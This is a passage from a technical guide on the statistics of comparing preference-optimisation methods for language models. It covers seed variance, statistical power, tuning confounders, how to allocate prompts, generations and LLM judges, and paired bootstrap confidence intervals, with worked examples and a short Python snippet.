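The next table gives the smallest true difference that Welch's test would detect 80% of the time, assuming both methods have the same standard deviation. The standard deviation of 0.75 comes from the three DPO runs that Li made after repairing the seed.

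| Runs per method | Standard deviation 0.75, threshold 5% | Standard deviation 2.2, threshold 5% | Standard deviation 2.2, threshold 0.26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 points | 6.8 points | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 4.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 1.0 point | 2.9 points | 4.3 points |

Three seeds are enough to detect a large difference. Li also trained SGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model learns from answers it generates during training. SGRPO averaged 58.0% over three seeds, nearly nine points above DPO, and the runs of each method varied by less than a point. The $t$-statistic for the difference is about 16.

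With a standard deviation of 2.2, detecting a one-point difference 80% of the time takes about 77 runs per method, or 146 at the corrected threshold. This is affordable at 1.5 billion parameters, where 77 runs of each of two methods would take about 46 GPU-hours and cost roughly $140 at Li's price of $3 an hour. At 7 billion parameters, where one DPO run took about six hours, the same comparison would need more than 900 GPU-hours.

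When many variants are compared with one baseline, the baseline should get the most runs. All 19 of Li's comparisons depend on the same five DPO runs, whose average has a standard error of about one point. If those runs scored low by chance, every variant looks better than it is. Fifteen more DPO runs would take about five GPU-hours and, if the spreads stayed the same, would cut the standard error of ORPO's lead from 1.05 to 0.57 points. The reduction would be nearly as large for several other comparisons.

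### Why "no winner" does not mean "no difference"

With so little power, the lack of a significant winner can't show that no variant is better than DPO. CDPO, which allows for wrong labels, led DPO by 0.96 points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 points worse to 4.0 points better. To show that a variant offers no useful gain, researchers have to decide in advance how large a gain would matter and then check that the whole interval lies below it. If one point would matter, CDPO fails that check, as do the variants ranked above it.

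Li's data contain good evidence that the losses differ. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest-scoring methods, the averages of the other 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If all 18 were equally good, it would be only about 1.1 points, given how much the five runs of each method vary. Analysis of variance, the usual test of whether several averages differ, takes the ratio of the squares of these two figures. The ratio is about 5, which chance would produce far less than once in a thousand experiments. Five seeds are too few to tell which variants beat DPO, but Li's estimate that the loss function is worth about one point looks too low for this model and test.

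All these calculations assume that each method's five scores come from five different training runs. That is uncertain because twelve methods each have identical losses across seeds. The accuracies may come from repaired runs and the losses from older ones. SimPO's average accuracy of 38.2% is close to the 38.7% it averaged after the repair and far from its earlier 43.4%, and DPO's 49.8% is closer to its repaired average of 49.1% than to its earlier 51.2%. If the differences in accuracy instead arose after training, the p-values don't account for variation between training seeds.

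Two other features of the training make the results harder to generalise. First, it was short. Li's settings of 400 micro-batches per pass, with one prompt per micro-batch and eight micro-batches per update, imply only 150 updates over three passes. With so few prompts per pass, the seed may have determined which pairs a run used as well as their order, which would widen the spread. Second, some variants trained abnormally. SPPO's loss rose to 84 and CalDPO's ended between 10 and 45, yet both scored above DPO.

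Li acknowledges that the study covers one model family, uses synthetic preference data and generates answers by always taking the most probable next word, and that human preferences or sampled answers might change the rankings. The rankings also depend on the choice of test. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, SimPO scored 26.7% and DPO 26.5%, so the only significant difference in the twenty-method comparison disappeared.

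### Seed spreads in other experiments

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report one of the more careful comparisons outside mathematics. Their method, GAPO, gives less weight to preference pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's weights change slightly. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with GAPO and with SimPO, using the same three new seeds for each. On AlpacaEval 2, GAPO's win rate averaged 38.19% with a standard deviation of 0.48, and SimPO's averaged 33.83% with a standard deviation of 1.40. Welch's test gives a $t$ of 5.1, a p-value of about 0.02 and a 95% interval for the difference of 1.3 to 7.5 points. GAPO probably does outperform SimPO in this set-up, but the size of its lead is poorly known.

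Cho and colleagues list the length-corrected win rates for each seed, which allows a paired t-test. GAPO led by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, an average of 3.07 with a standard error of 0.39. The paired test uses only these differences and gives a p-value of 0.016, while Welch's test on the same scores gives 0.041. Pairing makes sense when the same seed gives both methods the same data order, and it gains power if an order that improves one method's score also improves the other's. Three pairs are too few to show whether that happened here, so researchers should choose the test before they see the results.

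Cho and colleagues also point out that GAPO's worst length-corrected result beat SimPO's best. If two methods were equally good and each was run three times, every run of one would beat every run of the other 10% of the time, counting both directions. With five runs each, this would happen 0.8% of the time.

Cho and colleagues reported the seed they had used to develop GAPO separately, which is good practice. That seed gave GAPO a length-corrected win rate of 35.70%, higher than any of the three new seeds. This may be luck, since SimPO also did slightly better on that seed than its average on the new ones, but choices made during development can easily favour the seed used at the time. The main results table nevertheless shows the development figure. Its DPO and SimPO scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests that Cho and colleagues copied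 these baselines instead of retraining them. If so, GAPO's gaps over these baselines for that model include any differences between the two groups' set-ups.

The spreads measured so far differ a great deal, even for the same method:

| Experiment | Method | Runs | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters, twenty-method comparison | DPO | 5 | 2.27 |
| The same | ORPO | 5 | 0.60 |
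| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters, after the repair | DPO | 3 | 0.75 |
| The same | IPO | 3 | 0.27 |
| The same | KTO | 3 | 2.17 |
| The same | SimPO | 3 | 2.18 |
| GSM8K, 3 billion parameters | DPO | 2 | 2.84 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate, Mistral-7B | SimPO | 3 | 1.40 |
| The same | GAPO | 3 | 0.48 |

The figures for the repaired runs and for 3 billion parameters are larger than those Li reports because they come from the usual formula for a sample. The AlpacaEval figures may also include variation from generating and judging the answers.

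A standard deviation from so few runs is very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate; with five, it extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times. DPO's two figures at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.75 and 2.27, could therefore reflect the same true value. Showing that one method is more stable than another takes far more runs than papers usually include. Li calls IPO the most stable method based on three runs. Cho and colleagues note that GAPO's length-corrected scores varied less than SimPO's (0.72 against 1.37 points), but with three runs each, two methods with the same true spread would differ by at least this ratio 43% of the time.

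Repeated runs help readers only if the paper shows how much their results varied. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) replaces the "chosen" and "rejected" labels with graded quality scores and reports training with three seeds. On one mathematics benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.8% with this method and 65.3% with ordinary DPO. The accuracy tables give averages without spreads, so readers can't use them to compare this gain with the variation between seeds. The error bars in a figure of win rates during training combine variation between runs with variation between batches of test questions, so they don't show the variation between runs on its own.

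Mohsin and colleagues also use paired t-tests with a Bonferroni correction, which is a demanding combination with only three seeds. Their main comparison covers seven models and three benchmarks. If the correction covered all 21 combinations, a paired test on three seeds would need a $t$ above 20 to pass. A mean gain of five points would then pass only if the standard deviation of the gains across seeds were about 0.4 points or less.

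### Rankings that rest on one or two runs

Li claims that the ranking of methods reverses as models grow. SimPO came last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, where it scored 85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for SFT. But Li never repeated the larger runs with a working seed, so each method effectively has one run at that size.

The only way to judge such a gap is to use an estimate of the variation between runs from another experiment. If runs at 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If runs of each method instead had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, that of the difference would be 3.1. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO is weak evidence that it is better in the first case and almost no evidence in the second. Its lead of more than nine points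 over SFT is much harder to attribute to seeds.

That lead depends heavily on the scoring rule. Li's main scores count an answer as correct only if the model writes it in the required format. When Li used a more flexible rule to find the answer, DPO came first with 85.0%, and SimPO fell to fourth with 81.0%, less than a point above SFT. Li attributes the reversal at 7 billion parameters to formatting rather than better reasoning, and these figures support that explanation.

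Li ranks KTO above DPO at 3 billion parameters, but KTO's only run scored 15.3%, which is between the 12.4% and 16.5% from DPO's two runs. Two runs are far too few to estimate an average reliably. The 95% confidence interval for DPO's average accuracy extends 25 points either side of 14.4%, so it includes negative values, which are impossible.

A similar problem affects the preference-training results in *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a model sees images from inside a simulated apparatus and has to work out which controls someone operated outside it. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, then trained the fine-tuned model separately with DPO, SimPO and KTO. On the 200 hardest questions, which involve six successive events, SimPO scored 31.8% and DPO 30.5%. The SimPO figure is an average over two seeds. The DPO figure may come from one,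 because all of DPO's scores on the 200-question sets are multiples of half a percentage point, the value of a single question. Without a reported spread, a lead of about three questions doesn't justify ranking SimPO above DPO.

KTO scored 14.5% on the same questions, while the fine-tuned model it started from scored 20.0%. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that further training can weaken an ability the model already had. Starting all three methods from one fine-tuned model makes the comparison fairer, since none can benefit from a luckier start, but the result may be peculiar to that model. To find out, researchers would have to repeat both the fine-tuning and the preference training with new seeds.

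### Tuning as a confounder

Running more seeds can't correct an unfair choice of settings. Every method has constants to choose, such as $\beta$ and the learning rate, and a worse method can beat a better one if its constants are better chosen. More seeds would only make the estimate of that misleading difference more precise.

Trying many settings of a new method but running the baseline only once, at its default settings, also favours the new method by chance. Suppose a researcher runs a new loss once at each of 20 settings and keeps the best score. If the settings make no difference and runs have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the best score will still be about 4.1 points above the method's true average, which is as large as ORPO's lead in Li's table.

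Li ran each variant at its published default settings, without tuning, and argues that this reflects how practitioners work and avoids an unmanageable number of runs. Li concedes that tuning could narrow some gaps, but thinks it unlikely to change the conclusion, because no variant won even though the best one, ORPO, had a Cohen's d above 2. This argument is weak because ORPO already had a large lead without tuning, and a slightly larger or steadier lead might have passed the threshold.

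SimPO's settings raise a more serious doubt, since Li lists $\beta=0.1$ where SimPO's developers recommend 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO's loss multiplies the chosen answer's lead in average log-probability per token by $\beta$ and then subtracts a constant $\gamma$, so the target lead is $\gamma/\beta$. Li's values of $\gamma=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$ give a target of 5, so the chosen answer's typical token must be about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. With $\beta=2.5$ and the same $\gamma$, the target is 0.2, a factor of 1.2. Almost no pair can reach the first target, so nearly every pair keeps changing the model throughout training. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is too large to be seed noise, but it may be due to these constants rather than to the method itself.

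The learning rate could matter in the same way at 7 billion parameters. Li used $10^{-6}$ both for full fine-tuning and for LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate. At this size, SFT gained only 0.6 points over the starting model, possibly in part because the steps were too small. Training SFT and SimPO at several learning rates would show whether the ranking depends on the rate.

For a fair comparison, researchers should give every method, including the baseline, the same tuning budget, measured in either settings tried or GPU time, and search sensible ranges for each. They should choose each method's setting on validation data, discard the scores from the search, and train the chosen setting again with fresh seeds before using the test set.

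Choosing a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training, is also a form of tuning. Lin and colleagues chose theirs on 100 validation episodes. An accuracy near 30% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the choice among similar checkpoints is largely luck. They then tested on separate questions, so that luck does not inflate the reported scores.

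## Choosing the number of prompts, generations and judges

After training, a model's score still depends on which prompts were in the test, which answers the model sampled and which judge scored them. More prompts, generations and judges each reduce a different part of this uncertainty, and each requires a different amount of resources.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose a model answers $N$ prompts $K$ times each, and each answer scores 1 if it beats the baseline's answer and 0 if it loses. The score of generation $j$ on prompt $i$ has three parts:

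$$s_{ij}=\mu+a_i+e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's win rate over all the prompts that could have been in the test. The prompt effect $a_i$ is the gap between $\mu$ and the model's win rate on prompt $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the gap between that win rate and the score of one generation. The variance of $a_i$ is the prompt variance $V_p$, and the average variance of $e_{ij}$ is the generation variance $V_g$. The overall average therefore equals $\mu$ plus an average of $N$ independent prompt effects and an average of $NK$ independent generation effects. Averaging $n$ independent values divides their variance by $n$, so

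$$\text{Var}(\bar{s})=\frac{V_p}{N}+\frac{V_g}{NK}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this split for language-model tests and gives the formulas for pairing and sample size used below.

For example, a model that wins half its comparisons might have a prompt variance of 0.09 and a generation variance of 0.16. These add up to 0.25, the variance of a single win or loss.

| Prompts | Generations per prompt | Answers to judge | Standard error (points) |
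|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
| 500 | Unlimited | – | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 |

With $N$ prompts and $K$ generations per prompt, the generation term of the variance depends only on the total number of answers, $NK$, while the prompt term shrinks only as $N$ grows. Answering 2,000 prompts once therefore gives a more precise estimate than answering 500 prompts four times. A second generation per prompt makes sense when new prompts have run out or are expensive, which is common because benchmarks have a fixed size, such as the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

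When each prompt has several answers, Miller recommends averaging the scores for each prompt and computing the standard error from those averages. With four answers to each of 500 prompts, this gives a standard error of 1.6 points, whereas wrongly treating the answers as 2,000 independent results gives 1.1. The standard error should also account for related prompts. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage, and on one set of results Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for this grouping and 0.44 without it. Prompts written from one template could cause the same problem in a chat test.

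Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce generation variance. If a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, the prompt variance is 1/12 and the generation variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so its chance of being right on each question becomes either 0 or 1. The prompt variance rises to 1/4 and the generation variance falls to zero. The total is still 1/4, but generating more answers per question can no longer reduce any of it.

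When a score depends on a single token, the experimenter can use that token's probability instead of sampling it. The same works for a judge that answers "A" or "B", if its operator reveals the probabilities. This removes the randomness from sampling the verdict, but not from sampling the answer being judged.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

If two models answer different prompts, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two variances. If they answer the same prompts, a hard prompt tends to lower both scores, and subtraction removes what they share. A paired comparison therefore subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt and treats the differences as the data. The prompt variance of the difference is

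$$V_{p,A}+V_{p,B}-2\,\text{Cov}(a_A,a_B),$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the two models' prompt effects. Their generation variances still add up, because each model samples independently.

Suppose two models both have the variances of the earlier example, and their win rates on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.8. The prompt variance of the difference is $0.09+0.09-2\times0.8\times0.09=0.036$, and its generation variance is 0.32. On 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference, in points, would be:

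| | 1 generation | 4 generations | 16 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Paired | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error by two thirds here. Pairing alone helps little because most of the variance comes from generation, and averaging alone soon stops helping because the variance between prompts remains.

When each model gets one win or loss per prompt, only the prompts on which their results differ help show which model is better. If model A wins and B loses on 60 of 500 prompts, and B wins and A loses on 45, A leads by 3 points. The standard error is about $\sqrt{60+45}/500$, or 2.0 points, so the lead isn't significant. When a judge compares A's answers directly with B's, the result is already paired.

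Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how pairing and averaging affect the smallest significant difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models with accuracies near 50%, an unpaired difference without averaging must be at least about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

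An experiment would miss a true difference exactly at such a threshold half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, which raises Wang's 11 points to about 15 and the 2 to 4 points to about 3 to 6.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that paired generation variance usually exceeds paired prompt variance. On MATH500, the prompt part of the standard error was typically less than half the generation part. It was only about a sixth of the generation part in the case closest to preference optimisation, which compared two training runs from the same checkpoint on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one prediction per task, the gap between these runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5, though this average describes a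 stretch of training rather than one final model.

Wang also suggests a shortcut for judging differences reported in other papers. With one generation per prompt, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. On AlpacaEval 2, a win rate near 39% has an ordinary standard error of about 1.7 points. SimPO's 2.6-point lead over DPO in Meng and colleagues' experiment would then be about 1.5 standard errors, too small to be statistically significant.

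That estimate extrapolates from Wang's evidence, all of which comes from tests with right and wrong answers. These data do not show that judged chat behaves the same way. The balance between prompt and generation variance also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, generation variance was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt variance was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang did not correct for related questions, and the rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models do little better than guessing. Like every figure in this part, the results compare models that are already trained and leave out variation between training seeds.

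Miller's sample-size formula turns the variances into a number of prompts. For 80% power at the 5% level,

$$N=\frac{7.85\,(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K)}{\delta^2},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the prompt variance of the difference, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the two generation variances, and $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. The factor 7.85 is the square of 2.8. In the running example, detecting 3 points takes about 3,100 prompts with one generation each, 1,010 with four or 490 with sixteen.

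Miller calculates in an example that a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, and concludes that a new test should have at least 1,000. The example assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that their correlation is 0.5, which makes the variance of the difference 1/12, but Miller mistakenly uses 1/9. The corrected figure is 727 questions. Miller also assumes no generation variance, so most real comparisons will need more than that.

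Scores near the top or bottom of the scale vary less, which makes differences easier to detect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked models 30 questions in six paraphrases each to test whether fine-tuning had made them more self-interested. The smallest detectable change was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave it about 85% and 63% of the time. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

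### Metrics that change with K

All of this assumes that the metric is an average over generations, so that a larger $K$ gives a more precise estimate of the same quantity. With a metric such as "the worst of 25 generations", changing $K$ changes the quantity being estimated.

A "worst of 25" result can't be compared with a "worst of 10" result, or converted into one without the scores of the individual answers. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, with the same risk on every prompt. The worst of 5 answers is harmful on 10% of prompts, the worst of 25 on 40% and the worst of 100 on 87%. If instead all the risk falls on a tenth of the prompts, where each answer has a 20% chance of being harmful, the average is still 2% but the worst of 25 is harmful on only 10% of prompts.

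The choice of metric can also reverse a ranking. In an example based on one of Wang's, model A solves every problem 10% of the time, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 10%. But if a checker can pick out a correct solution from many attempts, A eventually solves every problem and B still solves only half. Wang notes that post-training can raise average accuracy while reducing diversity in this way. A paper that reports a best-of-$K$ or worst-of-$K$ metric should fix $K$ in advance and use the same value for every method.

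### How much a score depends on the judge

Some judges are lenient and others strict, and more prompts do nothing about it. Suppose $J$ judges, drawn from a panel of $T$, score every answer. In the model that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, use, the variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{V_p}{N}+\frac{V_g}{NK}+\frac{V_r}{NKJ}+\frac{V_j}{J}\cdot\frac{T-J}{T-1}$$

$V_j$ is the variance of the judges' average leniency. $V_r$ is the remaining variance in the verdicts, from sources such as a judge's inconsistency or its bias against one particular answer. The last term contains neither $N$ nor $K$.

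Zhu and colleagues had five chat models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and had the same five models score the answers from 1 to 10. With one judge and one answer per question, differences in leniency between judges made up more than 94% of the variance of a model's score. Three models came first, depending on which model judged.

The 94% applies to one model's score considered alone. In a comparison, leniency towards both models cancels, as the scores of the top two models show:

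| Judge | Score of Gemini 3 Flash | Score of GPT-5.2 | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 7.91 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.98 | 8.81 | +0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.20 | 8.67 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | 9.71 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.68 | 8.49 | +0.19 |

Across the judges, the two models' scores have variances of 0.43 and 0.34, but the difference between them has a variance of only 0.06. Nearly all of that 0.06 comes from GPT-5.2, the only judge that ranked GPT-5.2 first. An experimenter can therefore avoid much of the variation between judges by giving both models' answers to the same judge and leaving out judges related to either model.

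Models trained from the same starting point with DPO and SimPO are more alike than Gemini and GPT, so a judge's leniency probably cancels more completely between them. Judges can still disagree about which is better. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several methods and scored the results on MT-Bench with two judges. Under GPT-4.1, KTO scored 6.92 and RePO, their own method, scored 6.88. Under GPT-5.1, RePO led KTO by 5.43 to 5.32. The gaps are tiny and reported without confidence intervals, so the scores can't be used to rank the two methods, whether the reversal came from the judges or from generation variance.

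### Total evaluation error

Messing (2026) proposes a broader accounting of error, called total evaluation error, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The name comes from survey research, which treats every stage of a survey, including the wording of the questions, as a source of error. Messing estimates how much each stage of an automated evaluation contributes to the variance of the final average.

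In one application, three judges rated 141 answers from four chat models as safe or unsafe, following several wordings of their instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating. Differences between the answers contributed 20.8%, disagreements between judges over particular answers 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording 12.4%. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", so the disagreement was concentrated in a few borderline cases.

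In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected ones. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges vary. When Messing left out each judge in turn, the combined share of the three judge-related terms ranged from 68% to 83%.

Adding data can make an ordinary confidence interval less trustworthy. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The goal was to estimate the average verdict of three judges under five wordings. Intervals based on one judge and one wording performed reasonably with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches only 78% of the nominal 95% intervals contained that average.

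Adding prompts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct a judge's bias. If a judge's win rates are 2 points higher than the panel's, the standard error with 100 prompts is 5 points, and the 95% interval still contains the panel's value about 93% of the time. With 2,000 prompts the standard error is 1.1 points, and the interval contains the panel's value only 57% of the time.

Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16% of the variability in each comparison to the judge. This estimate comes from having one judge score the same replies twice, which produced the same label 98.5% of the time. It doesn't contradict Messing's results, because it measures the consistency of one judge rather than the differences between judges. Messing also measured repetition and found that it contributed less than 0.5% of the variance. Both studies therefore suggest that paying the same judge to score the same answer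 again adds too little information to be worth the money.

### Rotating the judges

Having every judge score every answer removes the effect of differences in leniency between judges, but multiplies the number of judge calls by the size of the panel. Zhu and colleagues' CyclicJudge instead gives each new answer to the next judge in a fixed rotation. Every judge then has equal weight in the average, and each answer needs only one call.

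They tested four ways of using the same number of calls on MT-Bench, drawing 5,000 subsamples for each. The table gives the share of subsamples in which the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

| Allocation | 5 calls per question | 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | About 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges on each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
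| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

With a single judge, making ten times as many calls made no difference. The percentages are large partly because the panel's top two models were only 0.03 points apart, so choosing the wrong one would matter little. On MindEval, a benchmark of 50 simulated therapy sessions, a single judge named a different winner in 20% of subsamples, while the other three allocations never did.

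The budgets in these tests include only judge calls. With five judge calls per question, rotation uses five generations and the all-judges design uses one, so rotation loses some of its advantage when generation is expensive.

Rotating judges requires no extra judgements, even with one generation per prompt. For example, the experimenter can shuffle 500 prompts and assign 100 to each of five judges. Without shuffling, one judge might get all the mathematics prompts in a test set sorted by topic. When comparing two models, the same judge should read both models' answers to a given prompt; otherwise the paired differences will include differences in leniency between judges.

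### A fixed panel or a sample of judges

Whether judge variance belongs in a confidence interval depends on which judges the claim covers. If the claim is about a panel of five named judges and all five take part, $J=T$ and the last term of the formula is zero. If the claim is about judges in general, the five are a sample from a much larger pool, so $(T-J)/(T-1)$ is close to 1 and the last term is about $V_j/J$.

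The uncertainty in a result can depend heavily on whether it describes only the judges used or all judges. On MT-Bench, Gemini's average lead over GPT-5.2 across five judges is 0.03 points, and the choice of judges adds no uncertainty if the result describes only those five. If they are treated as a random sample of all judges, variation between them alone gives a 95% interval from −0.32 to +0.39.

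Messing treats the judges as fixed when estimating the variances, because researchers choose them deliberately, but then widens the interval to allow for new judges. Messing acknowledges that this makes the interval too wide for a claim about a fixed panel; in simulations, it contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time.

Treating the judges as a fixed panel is usually better justified. Researchers don't choose judges at random, and the popular ones may be more alike than the wider pool. Three judges are also far too few to estimate $V_j$ well. A paper can name its judges, give the interval for that panel and list each judge's result separately, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on one of them.

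### Why agreement is not correctness

If every judge on a panel favours long answers and DPO has made a model's answers longer, all the judges will prefer the DPO model, so the variance between them will be close to zero and the interval will be narrow. In Zhu and colleagues' formula, this shared preference becomes part of the panel's average, and neither rotation nor a larger panel of similar judges can remove it. By the formula for correlated scores given earlier, the average of five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is only as precise as that of 1.7 independent judges.

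Averaging across judges removes errors that they don't share. On the Chatbot Arena matches, Messing found that three judges with five prompt wordings agreed with the human vote 72.5% of the time when they rated answers from 1 to 5, compared with 67.0% for a single judge. When they chose directly between the answers, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the voters, who often disagree with one another.

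Only evidence from outside the panel can show whether its verdicts are right. Kaplan compared the judge's labels on 60 replies with those of two reviewers, who agreed with it on 96% of the replies with a clear position. The judge also forced labels onto replies that were based on a misunderstanding of the question. But one of the reviewers was an AI assistant, and Kaplan labelled only 20 replies, so for most of the sample this is again agreement between models. For preference optimisation, a better check would be a few hundred human comparisons, including some where the preferred answer is shorter.

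### Spending a fixed budget

A small pilot shows which source of variation is worth reducing. For example, each model could answer 100 prompts twice, with three judges scoring every answer, for a total of 1,200 judge calls. From these scores the experimenter can estimate the generation variance and how much the gap between the models varies across prompts and across judges.

The variance across prompts of the difference between two models' averages overestimates the prompt variance, because it also includes the generation variance divided by $K$. In the running example, with two generations per prompt, it would be $0.036+0.32/2=0.196$, more than five times the true prompt variance. Wang's correction estimates the generation part from the spread of scores within each prompt and subtracts it. Without the correction, adding prompts doesn't remove the bias. On MATH500 with five generations per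 problem, the uncorrected estimate was off by 70% even with 2,000 problems.

The corrected estimate is still rough. With 100 prompts, the estimate of a true value of 0.036 could fall anywhere between zero and about 0.1. This is precise enough to show that generation variance is the larger part, but not to choose between six and eight generations. Messing likewise recommends using a pilot as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule.

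Experimenters must not use the pilot to pick favourable judges. Messing considers a developer who enters 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best result. He calculates that with one judge and one wording, the developer gains about 56 points on Chatbot Arena's Elo rating scale from noise alone. With three judges and five wordings, the gain falls to 32. Experimenters should therefore choose the panel by its agreement with human labels, and fix it before they see which method it favours.

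The budget can then go to the following, in this order:

1. Use every suitable prompt once, with the same prompts for both models and the judges in rotation.
2. When the prompts run out, add generations, giving each to the next judge. Stop when the generation variance of the difference, divided by $K$, is well below its prompt variance. In the running example the two are equal at about nine generations.
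3. Have several judges read the same answer only if judging is much cheaper than generating, or if the pilot shows strong disagreement over particular answers.
4. Do not pay for repeated verdicts from one judge on one answer.

If the experimenter can write new prompts at a price, the best number of generations per prompt is

$$K=\sqrt{\frac{\text{generation variance}}{\text{prompt variance}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new prompt}}{\text{cost of a generation and its verdict}}}$$

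with both variances taken from the paired difference, and the lower cost covering both models. In the running example, $K$ is about 3 if the two costs are equal and 6 if a new prompt costs four times as much.

Messing's test on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, supports prioritising the number of prompts. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan guided by a pilot, which sampled more questions until they ran out and then varied the wording of the instructions. At large budgets, the plan's error was about half that of asking every question once with a single wording. Repetition helped much less in Messing's test than in Wang's comparisons, probably because Messing was estimating the scores of single models. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in those estimates, and pairing removes much of that variance when models are compared.

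In the running example, with 4,000 judge calls for two models, the standard error is 1.3 points for 2,000 prompts answered once and 1.5 points for 500 prompts answered four times. If four judges read a single answer to each of 500 prompts, the standard error stays close to 2.7 points, assuming most of the generation variance comes from the answers and not the verdicts.

For a claim about training methods, spreading the judge calls over several training runs may give a more precise comparison. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, comparing one run of each method on 500 prompts, with four generations per prompt, gives a total standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing four runs of each method, with one generation per prompt, takes the same number of judge calls and reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points.

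## Computing bootstrapped confidence intervals

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval for the gap between two methods' scores. It treats the test prompts as representative of all the prompts the test could have included. It resamples these prompts to form a new test set, recomputes the gap and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the recomputed gaps approximates how much the gap would vary across fresh test sets.

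### The algorithm for two methods

1. Put all the scores that belong to one prompt in one row: every generation, under both methods.
2. Draw as many rows as there are prompts, at random and with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average each method's scores over the drawn rows and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh draws, for example 10,000 times.
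5. Sort the differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the 95% interval.

Statisticians call this the percentile bootstrap. Keeping each row whole makes the comparison paired. If a script draws DPO's prompts and SimPO's prompts separately, one method may get the easier prompts in a given resample, which makes the interval too wide. Wang applied both versions to the two SWE-bench training runs described earlier. The weaker run came out ahead in many unpaired resamples, so the better run's lead was visible only in the paired version.

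If every prompt has the same number of generations, one difference per prompt is all the computer needs. In Python, with one row per prompt and one column per generation in `simpo` and `dpo`:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(7)                  # bootstrap seed
d = simpo.mean(axis=1) - dpo.mean(axis=1)       # one difference per prompt
n = len(d)
gaps = [d[rng.integers(0, n, n)].mean() for _ in range(10_000)]
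low, high = np.percentile(gaps, [2.5, 97.5])
```

If the prompts come in groups, such as questions about one passage, the script should draw whole groups.

### One resample by hand

Suppose a test has eight prompts and each method answers every prompt twice, scoring 1 for a win over the baseline and 0 for a loss.

| Prompt | DPO's answers | SimPO's answers | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
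| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | +0.5 |
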